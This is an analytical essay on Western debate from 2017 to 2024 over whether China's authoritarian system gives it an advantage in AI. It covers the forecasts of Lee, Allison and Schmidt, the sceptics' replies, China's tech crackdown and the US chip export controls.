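# How Western opinion on China's authoritarian advantage in AI changed, 2017 to 2024

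## The claim that authoritarian rule helps a country lead in AI

From 2017 many Western politicians, executives and scholars expected China to overtake the United States in AI, partly because they thought an authoritarian state could collect data on its citizens, fund the industries it favoured and put new technology into use without asking the public. By 2023 the common view was that China trailed in the most capable AI models, and that its political system was one reason. In between, the Chinese government had cracked down on its own technology companies, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the American company OpenAI had released ChatGPT.

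Writers on the subject often merged three claims. The first is a forecast that China will lead the world in AI. The second, the authoritarian advantage, is that an authoritarian state's political system makes it better placed than a democracy to develop and deploy AI. Some writers also make a third claim, that AI strengthens authoritarian rule because it helps governments watch and control people.

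None of these claims implies another. China could take the lead because of its many engineers and large home market, even if its political system contributed nothing. Authoritarian rule could help with some kinds of AI while the United States stayed ahead on money and chips. The forecast is also ambiguous, since "lead" can mean the best research, the best products or the widest use. Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020), in *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, warned that it was not easy to say who leads or how to measure it.

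Some good evidence supports the claim that AI props up authoritarian governments. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 episodes of political unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial recognition. Local police bought more of it after unrest. Where they had built up a larger stock, weather that tends to go with unrest had a smaller effect on it. But a government can benefit from a technology without being good at inventing it. The opinions that shifted so much between 2017 and 2024 were about the forecast and the authoritarian advantage, so the following history traces those two claims.

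### Cat pictures and the case for an authoritarian advantage

The clearest statement of the authoritarian advantage came fairly late, in Tim Hwang's *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition* (June 2020). Hwang wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. He started with machine learning, the kind of AI in which a computer system improves by processing data.

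Suppose a company wants a program that recognises cats in photographs. It needs training data, in this case a large collection of pictures that people have labelled "cat", and a learning algorithm, the procedure that infers from those pictures what cats have in common. It also needs computing power, or compute, to carry out the enormous number of calculations involved, and talent, meaning people who can set up the system and judge whether it works. The product is a model, a piece of code that can pick out cats in pictures it has never processed. If any of these four inputs is missing, the company will usually end up with a poor model or none.

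A firm that already runs a website for cat lovers has a cost advantage over a rival that must buy its pictures or hire photographers, though a newcomer with an experienced team might still beat it. Hwang then compared political systems in the same way, asking which kind of state can get these inputs most easily.

He gave three reasons to expect that authoritarian states do:

- They can get data more easily. They may already run a surveillance network, and few laws stop them from making companies hand over what they hold. Hwang placed the advantage in ease of access and made no claim that these states hold more data in total.
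- They can deploy a system without public consent, then improve it with the data that its use produces. In a democracy citizens can sue, journalists can expose abuses and engineers can refuse to do the work.
- They have a stronger motive to invest. Better surveillance helps to keep the government in power, so spending on AI serves its most basic interest, whereas a democracy has to weigh AI against many other calls on its budget.

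This argument directly concerns only one of the four inputs, data. A state with a strong motive to invest can pay for compute and talent, but Hwang gave no reason to think that an authoritarian state gets more of either for its money or invents better algorithms.

Hwang used facial recognition as his example. The Chinese company SenseTime worked with the government on surveillance, which gave it a large supply of face images and the chance to test its products at scale. In the United States, researchers criticised the racial and gender bias of such systems, campaigners won municipal bans, and Google supported a moratorium. Hwang expected Chinese companies to keep leading in this field for the foreseeable future.

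He hedged the general claim more than many others who made it at the time. Authoritarian surveillance projects had sometimes been much less effective than commentators supposed. Citizens found ways around them, and bureaucratic infighting could waste a good technology. He concluded only that autocracies have an edge if everything else is equal.

Hwang proposed that democracies steer research toward AI that would suit them better, rather than weaken their privacy laws. He wanted governments to fund methods that need less real-world data, work on fairness, privacy and explaining a model's decisions (so that a democratic public might accept AI), and research into fooling surveillance systems. His example of a method that needs less data was AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaGo began by learning from 30 million moves in human games, while its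 successor AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in late 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself.

Hwang expected such methods to bring only "narrow parity", because simulation and self-play suit some tasks far better than others. He also pointed out that these methods replace data with compute, so democracies would have to secure plenty of affordable computing power. This was a minor point in his 2020 argument, which was about data.

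### Why faces differ from text

A facial recognition model needs many images of the same faces from different angles. Police cameras produce these images, and no private company has a comparable supply. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measures how much this data helps Chinese facial recognition firms. It compares firms whose police contracts came from districts with an above-median number of high-resolution surveillance cameras with firms whose police contracts came from districts with fewer. Every firm had a police contract, so the money and political connections that come with one cannot easily explain a difference between the groups. Firms with access to more data went on to release about two more commercial products over three years. A firm can reuse an algorithm it trained on police video in a commercial product, such as a system for shops.

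*AI-tocracy* supports the same conclusion. Two years after its first contract from police in an area with recent unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent, and was three times as likely to begin exporting. This is probably the best evidence offered for an authoritarian advantage, but all of it comes from one industry. Beraja and colleagues declined to conclude that Chinese innovation in AI depends mainly on repression, and they described most of the new products as small inventions.

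Street cameras do not collect the data needed to train a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models to produce and interpret language using very large amounts of text, which they want to be as varied as possible. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) described a leading Chinese dataset of the period, containing 2.3 terabytes of Chinese text and 300 gigabytes of English text from encyclopedias, novels, news and scientific literature.

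The amounts have since become huge. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Training DeepSeek V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia chips, or about eight weeks of continuous running.

A state could help with text too, by opening its archives or forcing companies to pool what they have. China had still not managed this by 2026. *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* (Pierson and Wang, The New York Times, August 2026) described surveillance and platform data as plentiful but scattered among departments and companies that do not share it. Chinese laboratories struggled to find enough useful data for their models. Language adds to the difficulty, because Chinese accounts for 1.3 percent of web content and English for nearly half, according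 to figures in The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026).

Compute was already a constraint on early Chinese models. Huawei stopped training the largest version of its PanGu model after 40 billion tokens, less than a three-hundredth of what DeepSeek later used. Alibaba planned to train its PLUG model for 120 days but cut the run to 35. Ding and Xiao took both as signs that a compute shortage had hurt performance. Both models date from April 2021, a year and a half before the United States broadly restricted chip sales.

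Research output shows a similar split between images and language. By the count in CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking*, China overtook the United States in computer vision research in 2017. In natural language processing, the field that produced language models, it did not do so in any year CSET counted.

At least one analyst saw early that "more data" was too crude a measure. *Much Ado About Data* (2019), from MacroPolo, an American think tank that studied the Chinese economy, assessed data by quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. It rated China ahead on access to data from public spaces and on depth, meaning how many sides of a person's life the data covers, and the United States ahead on quality and diversity. Quantity favored China less clearly than people assumed, because Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide, while WeChat had 1.1 billion and was weak outside China.

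The article ended by suggesting that new methods might make data matter less, and chips and talent matter more. That was a good guess about chips, but it was based on the expectation, which Hwang shared, that AI would come to need less data. Language models instead use far more data than the systems of 2019, though a surveillance state has no obvious head start in the kind of data they use.

### The 2017 plan

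Western writers who expected China to lead in AI could cite an official document. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which set goals for three dates. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, made the plan available in English within two weeks.

| By | General goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
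|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory, with some technologies and applications leading the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

The 2030 goal got most of the attention abroad, but it was a statement of ambition, not evidence that China would succeed. The plan's assessment of China's position was mixed. It listed massive data resources, huge demand and an open market among China's advantages, and called for using the socialist system's ability to concentrate resources on major projects, which is how the Communist Party describes an authoritarian advantage. It also said AI would help the state follow shifts in public mood and maintain "social stability",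 which fits Hwang's argument about motive. Yet it said that China lacked major original results in basic theory and core algorithms, was behind in high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers, which left it short of three of Hwang's four inputs.

China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, as Triolo and Goodrich (2018) noted in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, so the plan did not create the industry.

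Shortly before the plan, AlphaGo won two matches of Go, a game that originated in China. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The Chinese government had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, available in English as CSET's *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, so the match against Ke Jie can at most have added urgency to an existing policy.

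### Whose opinion changed

Western opinion can be traced in detail only for people who put their views on record: officials in testimony and strategy papers, executives in speeches and interviews, think-tank researchers in reports, and columnists. Their statements are dated, and they often gave reasons, so a reader can see when a particular person changed their mind and why they said they did. It is much harder to tell how many others agreed, or how sincere the speakers were.

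Executives in particular had something to gain. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as an early case of a technology company using China to ward off regulation. Zuckerberg may have been right, but his testimony is weak evidence of what informed people believed.

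Two studies of the press give a rough idea of how common such talk was. In one, published by CSET in August 2020, researchers searched more than 4,000 articles published from 2012 to 2019 by the news agency Reuters, the American defence site Defense One and the journal Foreign Affairs. They looked for a "competition frame", meaning language that presents AI as a race or battle between countries or companies, such as "arms race" or "Sputnik moment". The number of articles with the frame kept growing, but their share of all articles on AI peaked in 2015, before the 2017 plan. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to press for a change of policy came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

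In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 7.9 million articles from 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They searched the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI for four frames: competition, killer robots, mass unemployment and an economic gold rush. Only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent, used any of the four. Competition was the most common, with 1,702 occurrences, and its share was again highest in 2015. In 2020 it appeared in 1.3 percent of articles on AI, about the same as the nine-year average.

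The search relied on key phrases and missed some articles. When the researchers read a sample of 250 articles, they found six that the search should have counted. If the sample represents the articles in which the search found no frame, the search missed nearly 3,000, almost as many as it found. Even with those included, about 95 percent of articles on AI used none of the four frames.

The selection of sources is a bigger problem. The database omitted The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Post, and 28 percent of its articles on AI came from PR Newswire, which distributes company press releases. The competition frame also covers rivalry between firms, and Google was the organisation that appeared with it most often. An article could use the frame without predicting that China would win, let alone that it would win because it was a dictatorship.

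The two studies therefore can't show how many people held either belief. They did find that the language of an AI race was most prominent, relative to other writing on AI, in 2015, and that much of its later growth in absolute numbers came from growth in articles about AI of every kind. This is evidence against the idea that the 2017 plan suddenly led the Western press to adopt that language.

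## 2017 to 2020: forecasts that China would overtake the United States

China's 2017 plan gave worried Americans a set of dates to quote, even if it did not start the talk of an AI race. In November 2017 Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, told a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, that "by 2020 they will have caught up", referring to the Chinese. He added that they would be better than the Americans by 2025 and would dominate the AI industries by 2030.

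Schmidt was paraphrasing the plan, not making his own prediction. The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that he immediately attributed the statement to the Chinese government. His paraphrase was loose. "Caught up" is close to the plan's goal for 2020, but the goal for 2025 was to lead the world in some technologies and applications, a much more modest aim than being better than the United States. The goal for 2030 contained no mention of dominating anything.

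Schmidt gave his own forecast later, when an audience member asked whether the United States would still be the dominant AI power in five years. He assumed that the American lead would last about that long while China caught up very quickly, so the two countries might then be level. He found it hard to see how China could pass the United States by then. The five years ended in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

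Defense One reported the talk under the headline *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*. The article quoted the five-year American lead and mentioned that the dates came from the plan, but anyone who read only the headline saw an unqualified prediction attributed to an expert. A month later, the CNAS commentary *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) praised Schmidt's "wake-up call" and said China had announced it would lead the world in AI technology by 2025, although the plan's date for that was 2030.

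Schmidt's reasons for worrying had little to do with dictatorship. At AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie in Wuzhen, he had noticed that all the top Chinese computer scientists were there. Chinese programmers also kept placing at the top of international coding contests. He wanted the United States to spend more on basic research and to let in talented foreigners, including Iranians, whom the Trump administration was keeping out. He did not want it to copy Chinese policies.

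### Kai-Fu Lee and the age of implementation

Kai-Fu Lee's book *AI Superpowers*, published in September 2018, made a fuller argument. Lee was born in Taiwan, trained as an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and worked for Apple, Microsoft and Google, running Google's Chinese business until 2009. When the book came out, he headed Sinovation Ventures, a Beijing investment firm. Few people could speak to Americans about Chinese technology with as much authority, and he promoted the book widely in the United States.

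Lee's argument starts from the history of AI. At a talk published as Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, he counted only one real breakthrough in sixty-two years: deep learning, which uses many-layered networks and a huge amount of data to train a system for one narrow task, such as recognising faces or approving loans. He expected the next stretch of years to go mostly into applying it. In his terms AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, and he thought the second age would reward different strengths:

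- Engineers would matter more than geniuses. Lee guessed that Americans outnumbered Chinese ten to one among the thousand or so best AI experts in the world. Among the best hundred thousand he thought China had more, and among the best million a lot more.
- Data would matter most. The best way to improve a system, he said, was to get more data, not to hire three brilliant scientists. He reckoned that a Chinese company had three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and learned three to four times as much about each one, because people in China paid, ate, travelled and even begged by phone. Multiplying the two gave him roughly a tenfold advantage.
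- Chinese entrepreneurs were "gladiatorial". They had survived a market full of copycats, fought for every user and were quicker than Americans to adjust their products for profit.
- The government helped, mainly by telling everyone that AI was important.

Lee concluded that China was already ahead in making money from AI, although its technology was still well behind. Reports differ on when he expected it to lead outright. Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*, gave the date as within a decade, while NYU Tandon School of Engineering's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US* reported that China could pass America in sophistication in as few as two years. These forecasts probably refer to different things, since a country can be first to put AI into shops and banks long before it leads in research. Barrett (2018), in *Ex-Google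 Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*, quoted Lee drawing this distinction and describing the race as one to implement faster rather than to invent better.

Very little of the advantage Lee described depends on authoritarian rule. The data he had in mind came from takeaway orders and bicycle rentals, and it belonged to the private companies whose apps people used. A democracy with as many smartphone users would have most of the same advantage. Lee agreed that Americans cared more about privacy, but said that Chinese consumers were beginning to ask for it and that selling personal data was already a crime in China.

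Lee also gives the state a smaller role than the phrase "government support" suggests. As far as he knew, the 2017 plan came with no money from the State Council. After reading it, banks became more willing to buy AI software, and the companies he had invested in sold more. Local governments did more. Lee described a new city the size of Chicago with separate levels for pedestrians and cars, so that driverless vehicles would not hit people. A government that needs nobody's consent may well have an edge in projects like this, as Hwang later argued, but that advantage is a small part of Lee's case.

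The weak point of Lee's forecast was its assumption that there would be no other breakthrough comparable to deep learning. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and that the United States would probably lead another breakthrough if one came. Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design on which large language models are based, in June 2017, more than a year before his book appeared.

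### Allison and Schmidt's indicators

Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist known for his work on war between rising and ruling powers, supported the forecast with a long list of numbers. The National Interest published his essay in late 2019 as *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, under his name alone. The Belfer Center published a second version in August 2020 as *Is China Beating the U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, with Schmidt as co-author. The text and the forecast are nearly the same in both: the United States would keep a narrow lead for five years, and then China would catch up and quickly pass it.

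Some of their figures compare the two countries directly, and others compare one leading company from each:

| Indicator | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile payments in 2018 | $19 trillion | under $1 trillion |
| Users of a payment app | 900 million (WeChat Pay) | 22 million (Apple Pay) |
| Users of speech software | 700 million (iFlytek) | 375 million (Siri) |
| Share of venture capital for AI in 2018 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
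| Places among the 500 fastest supercomputers | 219 | 116 |
| Computer science graduates per year | 185,000 | 65,000 |

Allison and Schmidt added that Chinese teams had taken the top five places in a 2018 facial recognition contest and that China had filed 2.5 times as many AI patents as the United States that year. They also cited a projection by the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an American research institute, that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 50% of AI papers in 2019, the top 10% in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025.

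Many of these numbers measure China's size. Mobile payments are relevant to AI only because they leave records that a company can use to train a model to predict what people will buy or whether they will repay loans. Americans had less reason to switch to paying by phone because they already had credit cards. Allison and Schmidt themselves warned that patents vary in quality and that China was still behind in breakthrough papers.

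They were less careful with a venture capitalist's estimate that Chinese facial recognition companies had a million times more images than their American rivals. They also reported that the Party had given four of these companies access to a database of 1.4 billion citizens' photographs. If that was roughly how many images the Chinese companies had, the estimate would leave their American rivals with about 1,400, which is hard to believe given how many photographs Facebook held.

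Allison and Schmidt underestimated the importance of chips. They made a sound forecast that the United States would stay ahead in advanced semiconductors for the next decade, but gave that lead little weight because they believed that "brain power matters more than computing power" in AI. In the same year as the second version, OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT. Training it took an enormous amount of computing power.

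Politics plays a much larger part in this essay than in Lee's book. Allison and Schmidt argued that China's government, laws and public attitudes all encouraged AI, while Americans faced obstacles in each. They thought the United States had essentially conceded facial recognition, which San Francisco had banned for city use. In a survey they cited, equal numbers of Americans were very willing and very unwilling to share personal data for health and safety, while in China the willing outnumbered the unwilling five to one. Other American handicaps they listed included distrust of government, laws that made it hard to assemble large datasets, technology companies reluctant to work with the military, and the threat of regulation and antitrust cases.

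They argued that AI was "mission critical" for the Party. Governing 1.4 billion people from the centre is extremely difficult, and AI might let the Party do so indefinitely. This is a stronger form of Hwang's point about motive, and it conflates the claim that dictatorship helps AI with the claim that AI helps dictatorship.

If people in China do mind less about privacy, the resulting advantage comes from culture rather than the political system, and a democratic China would have it too. A survey can't easily settle whether they mind less, since people who live under a surveillance state may not tell a pollster that they object to it.

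Allison and Schmidt attached the same condition to their forecast as Lee did to his. China would have the advantage if the next decade was one of implementation, because it had more data and plenty of cheap labour to clean it. If progress depended on new breakthroughs on the scale of deep learning, the United States would be ahead. Half of the world's AI "superstars" worked for American companies, which could recruit from the whole world, whereas China had naturalised only about a thousand foreigners in the previous year. Readers could easily take the essay as a warning about the strengths of a closed society, but its point about recruitment was an argument for openness.

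The two essays and Lee's book are not independent sources, because Allison took his account of China's AI surge from the book. He also borrowed its distinction between making breakthroughs and implementing them, and repeated Lee's comparison of China's data to Saudi Arabia's oil. Lee had shown him around Beijing's technology district.

### What the sceptics said at the time

Several specialists on Chinese technology thought the alarm was premature. In a February 2018 report for the think tank New America, Triolo and Goodrich called it "unfounded" to say that China had already surpassed the United States. They pointed to China's shortage of advanced university programmes, qualified teachers and AI companies.

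A month later Jeffrey Ding, a researcher at Oxford University, tried to measure the gap. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) considered four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and commercial companies. For each driver, Ding estimated a country's share of the world total, then combined the shares into an index from 0 to 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33, with China ahead only in data.

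Ding then checked whether data could make up for the other three drivers. He found that China would draw level only if data counted for more than four times as much as each of them, which would make it over half of the index. Six months later, Lee in effect claimed that data was that important and would stay so.

Ding called the index a first estimate and warned that he had few reliable measures to work with. The index also covered only a single moment, and a country with half its rival's capacity can still overtake it in ten years. It is therefore good evidence against the view that China was already winning, but weaker evidence against the forecasts of Allison or Lee. The index does show how far China had to go. By one estimate Ding used, China would have had to grow its core AI industry tenfold in three years to meet the plan's 2020 target.

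Ding also doubted that the Chinese system worked the way many Westerners imagined. The central government gave guidance, but ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments followed their own interests. Rules that kept foreign companies away from Chinese data helped domestic firms at home but made it harder for them to pool data across borders. A new data protection law might end any benefit they had gained from lax privacy rules. Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* quoted him calling some of the rhetoric "overblown". Allison and Schmidt cited his 2019 testimony to a congressional commission for the plan's targets but did not discuss his index.

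Matt Sheehan, an analyst at MacroPolo, compared the AI plan to a "wish list" in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018). The plan's famous goals take up 530 words in English, and another 6,704 words list things the government wanted built, from maritime robots to smart fisheries. Local officials who want promotion pick something from the list and pay for it with subsidies and public contracts. Americans tended to picture something like China's high-speed railway, for which the central government had spent about $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track in a decade.

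In Sheehan's account, China's political system helps by creating demand for known technology, through the Party's control over officials' careers. He expected this method to waste tens of billions of dollars but thought it might still meet the plan's economic goals. He was much less sure that it would produce breakthroughs. Deep learning had come from a few researchers in a neglected area of the field, and one of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had left the United States for Canada partly in protest at military funding.

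Sheehan's 2019 MacroPolo article on data also undermines Lee's claim of a tenfold advantage, which left out Facebook's huge audience abroad and the quality of the data. For example, a system trained to predict heavy smog from false pollution records would learn the wrong patterns, and Sheehan thought inaccurate records were common in China. American hospitals and companies had also digitised far more of their files than Chinese ones had. Even China's surveillance network was less impressive than its reputation, since many cameras had no AI and many of those that did could not feed their data into larger systems.

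He still saw some advantage for China. The users of Chinese apps ranged from rich Shanghai residents to poor farmers in Guizhou, and detailed data on such a mixed population might help Chinese companies sell to other developing countries.

### Who gained from the alarm

Some critics have since argued that the forecasts spread because they were useful to technology companies. Transformer describes companies that invoked China to get government contracts or to avoid regulation, as Zuckerberg did before the Senate in 2018. It also recounts a New Yorker report that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for human-level AI. He reportedly said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up, and one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

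Schmidt had interests of his own. When he spoke in 2017, he chaired both Alphabet and a board that advised the Pentagon on technology, and in that talk he urged the military to write AI into every procurement contract. The 2020 essay listed possible antitrust action against the big American technology companies as a national weakness, and Schmidt had run one of those companies. Vanian (2020) reported in *Former Google chief Eric Schmidt warns of China's "high-tech authoritarianism"* that he was asking in August 2020 for billions of dollars more in research funding. By then he chaired the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body Congress had set up.

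In the first version of his essay, Allison wrote that he had worked on it for a year with a prominent technology industry leader who wished to remain anonymous. The wording of the second version makes it almost certain that this was Schmidt. If so, the 2019 essay quoted Schmidt as an authority and recommended his commission's work without telling readers that he had helped write it.

Lee invested almost entirely in Chinese companies and stood to gain if people thought they would win. But he was open about this interest and volunteered the main objection to his own forecast.

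These interests do not make the forecasts false. Transformer accepts that some of the people who warned about China were sincere, and Zuckerberg's warning about facial recognition fits the evidence that Chinese companies were strong in that field. But the interests are a good reason to check the numbers, and those in the 2020 essay needed checking. Some of the advice was sound whether or not the forecasts were right. Ding, who thought the threat was exaggerated, agreed with Schmidt that the United States should attract and keep talented researchers.

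## 2020 to 2022: the tech crackdown and the chip export controls

The most official and the most extreme forecasts that China would overtake the United States in AI both appeared in 2021. By then the Chinese government had cracked down on the companies those forecasts relied on, and people in Washington were starting to treat chips as China's greatest weakness.

### The warnings of 2021

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI), the advisory body that Schmidt chaired, finished its work in March 2021. Its *Final Report* said that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to become the world's AI leader within a decade if current trends did not change. A more careful chapter of the report, *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, acknowledged that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead and gave China a "reasonable chance" of overtaking it. *Letter from the Chair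 and Vice Chair*, by Schmidt and Work, called China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications. These assessments were milder than the essay Schmidt had published with Allison seven months earlier, which said China would catch up after about five years and then quickly pull ahead.

The commissioners credited China with moving faster and with more determination, guided by government plans, but they did not argue that dictatorship gave it its strength. They saw authoritarian rule mainly as the reason a Chinese lead would be dangerous, and wrote that China's research and investment would not worry them at all if a single-party authoritarian government were not in charge. They ruled out a state-directed economy or a five-year plan for the United States. Instead, they asked for federal spending on civilian AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026, perhaps $35 billion to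 revive American chipmaking, and controls on chipmaking equipment, coordinated with allies. Senior executives of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sat on the commission, and all four companies sold cloud computing to the government.

Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, took the extreme position. In October 2021 he told the Financial Times that the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that it was "already a done deal". DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) and the Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal (2021) both presented this as a claim that China had won. Within days, according to The War Zone's *Ex-Air Force Tech Boss Eviscerates Pentagon For Already Losing The AI Race*, Chaillan insisted he had never said the AI war was lost, only that it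 would be if Americans didn't wake up, which is hard to reconcile with "already a done deal".

Most of Chaillan's evidence concerned the Pentagon. He complained that it put officers with no IT experience in charge of systems for millions of users, and that cyber defences in some departments were at "kindergarten level". He also said that Google was reluctant to work with the military while Chinese companies worked for their government, and that debates about ethics slowed the Americans down. Those two points bear on the authoritarian advantage, but his reported remarks included no comparison of Chinese and American AI systems. The Army's chief information officer, Raj Iyer, called the idea of a Chinese lead in military AI "absolutely not true", and The Next Web's *Sorry former Pentagon expert, but China is nowhere near winning the AI race* (2021) dismissed it as propaganda.

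Two months later, Allison, Klyman and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Great Tech Rivalry* that China was a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in AI and already the undisputed leader in many parts of the field. The phrase came from Schmidt, who had also reviewed the paper before publication and came first in its list of sources on AI, which included his own commission. The paper also repeated Chaillan's "done deal" without his denial. Someone who read the forecast in a government report, a newspaper and a Harvard paper could easily have counted three confirmations, but these were largely the same few people quoting each other.

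Many of the numbers were also old. The paper repeated the claim that Chinese start-ups had received half of all venture capital for AI in 2018, but the article it cited was published in February 2018 and covered 2017. It added some newer evidence, such as China's overtaking the United States in total citations of AI papers in 2020, and reported that seven of the ten most valuable AI start-ups were American. It also kept the condition from Allison's earlier essay that the United States would have the advantage if the big advances came from algorithms, with the significant addition of hardware.

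### From Ant Group to Didi

On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. Ten days later the authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled. Ant had been about to raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. Ma disappeared from public view for almost three months, and the campaign spread to other companies:

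- In April 2021 the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its dominant position.
- In July 2021, two days after the ride-hailing company Didi had raised $4.4 billion in New York, the internet regulator opened a security review of it. The regulator then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. Later that month the government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects.
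- In August 2021 the government limited children to three hours of online games a week, and the legislature passed a strict law on personal data.
- In July 2022 the internet regulator fined Didi about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion). Didi had already left the New York Stock Exchange.

Chinese technology companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value. Alibaba's New York shares fell by about 80 percent between October 2020 and October 2022, although pandemic lockdowns and a worldwide slump in technology shares account for part of that fall. In December 2021, more than a year into the decline, Allison and his co-authors still cited the stock market as evidence of Chinese strength, noting that seven of the world's twenty most valuable internet companies were Chinese.

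The crackdown hit much of what the earlier forecasts had relied on. Kai-Fu Lee had based his forecast on combative entrepreneurs and data from consumer apps. Allison had pointed to mobile payments, and Ant ran one of China's two big payment systems.

### Self-harm or steering

Many Western observers concluded that the Party was damaging its own economy. The investor George Soros argued in the Financial Times in August 2021 that the crackdown showed Xi Jinping did not understand the market economy. The argument extends easily to AI. A government that can build a city for driverless cars without anyone's consent can also cancel the largest share listing in history. Founders who have watched that happen have less reason to build big companies, and investors have less reason to fund them. Economists call this the risk of expropriation, and Beraja and colleagues use Ma as their example.

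Others saw a strategy in the crackdown. The American economics writer Noah Smith suggested in July 2021 that China's leaders were attacking consumer internet companies to push money and engineers into industries that add to national power, such as semiconductors. If he was right, the crackdown showed an authoritarian advantage, because a democracy would struggle to redirect an industry so abruptly.

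Some later evidence supports each view. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, found in its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) that China had a state-directed manufacturing base "without historic parallel". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) adds that data from Chinese industry is used to improve AI models. These findings fit the idea of steering, but the annual report attributes the manufacturing base to years of state support under a 2015 industrial plan, so they are weak evidence that punishing Alibaba helped. The steering had achieved little on advanced chips by 2024. ITIF (2024), an American think tank, put China's leading chipmaker about five years behind Taiwan's TSMC, and quoted an industry analyst who thought the gap was still two generations, as it had been ten years earlier.

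Kyle Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, described Chinese AI companies, especially start-ups, as short of capital as well as chips. Alibaba planned to invest a little over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The shortage of capital is consistent with the crackdown having scared investors, though China's weak economy and American limits on investment in Chinese technology probably contributed too.

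The steering argument depends on consumer apps and hard technology being separate industries, but the company that regulators fined in April 2021 was training one of China's first large language models that month.

### The export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued its export controls. As *High Technology Competition* sets out, the rules banned sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and barred Americans from helping Chinese companies to develop advanced chips. They also covered products made in other countries with American technology, so China could not simply buy from a Taiwanese factory instead. Since 2019 China had already been unable to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

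The rule originally applied to AI chips that were very fast at calculation and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Connection speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. The chips constantly pass results to each other, and they spend much of their time waiting if the connections are slow. Nvidia's A100 and H100, the standard chips for this work, met both criteria, so the rule covered them. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which was much the same as the A100 but had slower connections.

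American officials chose compute because it is the easiest input to withhold. Researchers publish their algorithms, data is easy to copy, and talented people can move or learn. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones or the machines that produce them. Schmidt and Work had worried about what this concentration meant for the United States, because a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, produced the vast majority of cutting-edge chips. They had also noticed that frontier research needed rapidly increasing amounts of computing power. This emphasis on compute was a change from Schmidt's 2020 essay, which had ranked brain power above computing power.

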